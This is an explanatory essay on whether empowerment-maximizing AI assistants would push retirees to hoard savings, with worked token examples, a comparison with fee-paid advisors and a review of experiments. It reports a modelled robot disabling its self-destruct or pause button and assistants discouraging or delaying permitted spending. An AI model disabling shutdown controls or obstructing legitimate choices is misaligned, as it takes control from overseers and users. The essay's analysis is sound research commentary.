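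Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an AI system that suggests code to programmers. They reasoned that typing the predictable parts of a program gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write those parts and stop where a real decision begins. To train it, they took programs that people had written and selected the longest continuation whose combined probability, according to a language model, stayed above a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, if the next four words had probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 30%, the assistant would learn to write the first three (77% combined) and leave the fourth to the programmer, because including it would lower the combined probability to 23%. This method doesn't reward the assistant for finishing a program, but it also doesn't count anything the programmer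 holds in reserve, so it gives the assistant no reason to hoard.

### Three tokens

A small example shows how the other versions treat spending. A woman has three tokens and can do one activity a day. Staying at home is free, and the three other activities cost one, two and three tokens. With k tokens left, she can afford k + 1 activities tomorrow, so her empowerment is log2(k + 1) bits: 2 bits with three tokens, 1.58 with two, 1 with one, and 0 with none.

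If the assistant maximizes the bits of empowerment she will have tomorrow, it will advise her to stay at home today, because that leaves her with 2 bits, while the cheapest outing would leave her with 1.58. It will give the same advice every day for the same reason. If she always follows it, she will die with three unspent tokens, having stayed at home every day although she had four options.

The assistant still favors saving if it adds up the bits over many days. Today's four options are worth 2 bits whichever she picks, so her choice affects only the scores of later days, which spending lowers. With a discount factor of 0.5, never spending scores 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4, while using all three tokens today scores only 2. Heavier discounting narrows this gap but can't reverse it, and neither can a finite life. On her last day, all her choices score the same because no later days remain, so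 the assistant still has no reason to recommend an outing.

Heitzig and Potham give credit for a goal that holds now, but that credit isn't enough by itself to make an outing score higher than staying at home. Suppose each activity is a possible goal and the discount factor is 0.9, so that an activity she could do tomorrow counts as 0.9² = 0.81. If she goes on the one-token outing, it counts as 1 and the two other activities she can still afford count as 0.81 each, for a total of 2.62. If she stays at home, that counts as 1 and the other three activities count as 0.81 each, for a total of 3.43. Staying at home counts as 1 because Heitzig and Potham require every state to fulfil some possible goal, and an assistant that knows nothing about her wishes has to treat another evening at home as equal to any other achievement.

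The advice begins to change if achievements last, as "having been to Japan" stays true after she flies home. Suppose her possible goals are to have done each activity at least once, and she has already spent a day at home. Another day at home leaves her with one goal reached and three still open, for a total of 3.43. The one-token outing leaves her with two reached and one open, for a total of 2.81. The assistant still recommends waiting, but now the discount matters, because the outing scores higher once tomorrow counts for less than about 71% of today. On her last day, the outing scores 2 and staying home scores 1. If the discount came only from the risk of death, the assistant would recommend the outing once she had more than a 29% chance of dying before her next opportunity. A retiree who decides once a year would have to be very old or very ill to get that advice.

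Other changes have a larger effect:

- **Adding enjoyment.** Du and colleagues make empowerment one term in a sum, beside general aims such as avoiding collisions. A designer could add enjoyment in the same way. If each one-token outing is worth 1 point and each of tomorrow's bits is worth 1.5, the first token costs 0.6 points to spend, the second 0.9 and the third 1.5. The assistant would recommend spending two tokens and keeping one in reserve.
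- **Learning what she wants.** Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it. In the first version of their metric above, where achievements don't last, the assistant would recommend the one-token outing if it were at least 64% sure that this was what she wanted, with the other three activities equally likely. This brings back the guessing that empowerment was meant to avoid, though the other options still count for something if the guess is wrong.
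- **Counting choices she makes.** A woman who always stays at home has no influence in practice, however many tokens she holds. Consider a simplified version of the 2024 measure that counts, over ten days, how much information her choices carry about what she does. She could use up to three tokens in 286 different ways, and the score is highest if all of them are equally likely. In 220 of them, or 77%, she uses all three tokens, and in only one does she use none.

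The last of these encourages spending most strongly, but it does so by rewarding her for being unpredictable. If she predictably took the same holiday every June, that holiday would add nothing to the score, however much she loved it.

The example also assumes that every token makes something new possible. If nothing cost more than two tokens, the third would add no bits, and the assistant would not object to her spending it. An assistant that looked one month ahead might likewise assign no value to most of a retiree's million dollars, because she could hardly use it all in that time, but one that looked thirty years ahead would find possible uses for nearly all of it.

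Human error can have a similar effect. According to Heitzig and Potham, too many options reduce a person's power because she is more likely to pick the wrong one. If she is four times as likely to choose the activity she wants as any particular alternative, the best number of options under their formula is three. The fourth activity, which the third token pays for, would slightly lower her score. But the assistant wouldn't have to recommend spending the token, because it could leave the fourth activity off the list.

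### Advisor and assistant compared

| | Advisor paid on assets | Assistant that maximizes empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score rise with what the person holds? | Yes, in proportion | Usually, but by less for each extra dollar |
| Can the helper influence spending? | Yes, through advice | Yes, through advice, and directly if it controls payments |
| Does the person defer? | Often on investments, less clear on spending | Unknown for savings |
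| Does feedback come in time? | Rarely, if the client spends too little | Quickly for code, but no sooner than the advisor's for savings |
| What else restrains the helper? | Legal duty, competition, concern for the client | Other terms in the objective, obedience, changes by its designers |

An advisor has motives besides the fee, so he may recommend a $50,000 withdrawal even though it reduces his fee. An assistant's whole objective may be the empowerment metric, in which case a strict maximizer would act on even the smallest difference in score. If tokens in the example are worth $1,000 each, a woman with $1 million loses only 0.07 bits by withdrawing $50,000. The assistant would still advise against the withdrawal, because nothing in its objective favors it.

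Heitzig and Potham avoid strict maximization, partly because their metric may miss something important about human power. Their assistant chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × score), where β sets how strongly it prefers higher-scoring actions. With β at 5, as in their 2025 experiment, and the other settings at 1, it would advise the woman against the withdrawal 56% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. That figure would be the same however many years the assistant looked ahead, because their formula doesn't add the same loss again each year. An assistant that added up the loss over twenty years would advise against the withdrawal more than 99% of the time.

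Withdrawing the same $50,000 would lower the token score of a woman with $100,000 by nearly a full bit, and Heitzig and Potham's assistant would advise her against it 97% of the time. Her advisor would lose $500 a year in fees, the same as with the richer client. The token score falls most steeply for people with the least, whereas the fee falls at the same rate for everyone. Heitzig and Potham deliberately widen this difference to protect people who have few choices left. In their long-term formula, with the settings at 1, giving up the last of three tokens has six times the effect of giving up the first. Such an assistant would be most cautious with people who may need caution. It would least restrain people with comfortable savings, who provide most of the evidence for underspending.

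Some spending also increases what a person can do. Suppose the woman with three tokens has a bad hip and can manage only two of the four activities, which gives her 1 bit. If she spends one token on an operation, she can afford three activities and manage all of them, which gives her 1.58 bits. The assistant would recommend the operation, and it might recommend a language course or a hearing aid for the same reason. An advisor paid on assets loses $200 a year if she withdraws $20,000 for the operation, though many advisors would still encourage her to have it.

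How the assistant treats gifts depends on whose options it counts. If it counts only the retiree's, money she gives her daughter is a loss, as it is for the advisor. But Heitzig and Potham's formula counts everyone's options and gives extra weight to people with the least. If the retiree has seven tokens and her daughter has none, their combined score rises when she gives her daughter three. Ordinary spending also passes money to someone else, so an assistant that counted a whole population's options might have much less reason to discourage it.

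### Obedience and advice

An assistant that follows instructions leaves the final choice to the person. Heitzig and Potham's argument that their assistant would eventually obey also applies to the 2024 measure, because that measure also takes the assistant's own behaviour into account. If the assistant were going to refuse tomorrow, her three tokens would buy nothing and add no bits to the score, so the assistant can't raise the score by permanently keeping her from spending her money.

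Heitzig and Potham predict that the assistant would ask for confirmation, but these requests would only delay a withdrawal. In one of their models, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, her chance of getting what she meant is 89% after the discount. One request for confirmation raises this to 96.4%, and a second lowers it to 95.8%. With these settings, a retiree would have to confirm only once.

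An assistant that carries out every order could still show accumulation bias. Advisors can't refuse a withdrawal either, but they can discourage one, and the assistant could do the same. In the simple version of the token example, persuading her to stay at home scores higher than refusing her money, because she could still spend it tomorrow and the score counts that possibility in full. Under the 2024 measure, however, if the assistant persuaded her so well that she never went out, the score would fall to zero because her choices would have no influence.

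How much this matters depends on whether people defer to the advice they get. When Canadian clients had to change advisors, the new advisor strongly influenced how much they held in stocks. The empowerment papers contain no similar evidence about savings. A retiree may find it easier to ignore a computer than an advisor she has known for twenty years, or she may trust the computer more because it earns no fee.

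Late feedback is a problem for both the assistant and the advisor. A programmer can delete an assistant's bad suggestion in seconds, but a retiree may not regret the trips she didn't take until she is too frail to go. If designers train an assistant on how pleased its users are today, it may learn to congratulate a proud saver on her balance, just as an advisor might. Unlike anyone supervising human advisors, though, designers can run the assistant through thousands of simulated retirements before anyone uses it, and check how much money the simulated people leave behind.

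Designers can also rewrite an objective directly, whereas a new fee may not change a sincere advisor's mind. But a client can dismiss an advisor, and that may be harder with some assistants. In another of Heitzig and Potham's models, a robot can disable its pause button and its self-destruct button. For most settings, they predict that it would disable the self-destruct button, because using that button would permanently deprive the person of the robot's help. It would leave the pause button working unless it predicted that the person would use it too often or lose too much while the robot was off. An advisor also has a reason to avoid dismissal, but can't take away the client's right to leave.

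### What the experiments have tested

In the most realistic test, 18 programmers used both the assistant from Ellis and colleagues and a strong alternative. They preferred the empowerment assistant 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted a larger share of them and later deleted less of what they had accepted. If anything, its main strength was stopping at the right point and letting the person decide. Ellis and colleagues believe they were the first to use empowerment to train an assistant based on a large language model, so there is little experience with such systems outside small simulations.

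The simulations also show assistants opening up possibilities for people. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way, although it had no information about where she wanted to go. The 2024 measure did well in Overcooked, a game in which a simulated cook and an assistant share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the empowerment assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's aims.

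In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that assistants trained to maximize one user's empowerment can harm other people. They trained the assistants on small grids that the user shared with a bystander. Compared with random behaviour, the assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that instead inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49% to 96%. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant learned not to move it because moving it never helped the user.

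This result is evidence that an assistant can neglect something its objective leaves out, and the simplest empowerment objective leaves out enjoyment. The user lost nothing, however, so the result isn't evidence of accumulation bias. Yang and colleagues also measured empowerment only three steps ahead, which is too short a horizon for a problem like saving for old age.

None of these experiments tested for accumulation bias, because none gave the person a fixed stock of money or any other resource that had to last and was worth having only if she eventually used it. On the grids, the assistant mostly helped by removing obstacles, which makes a goal easier to reach and leaves more options open. A retiree who spends savings gives up options to reach a goal, so success on those tasks is weak evidence of how the same assistant would advise her.

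A first test could use the token example almost unchanged. Researchers could give a simulated person three tokens, a limited number of days and an activity she enjoys, and hide her preference from the assistant. They could train assistants on the different versions of the metric and record how many tokens she has left at the end. To separate sensible caution from bias, some simulated people should face a bill on the last day and others should not. An assistant with good judgment would advise the first group to keep enough for the bill and the second to use all their tokens. An assistant with accumulation bias would advise both groups to keep their tokens, even after being told that the second group had no bill coming.
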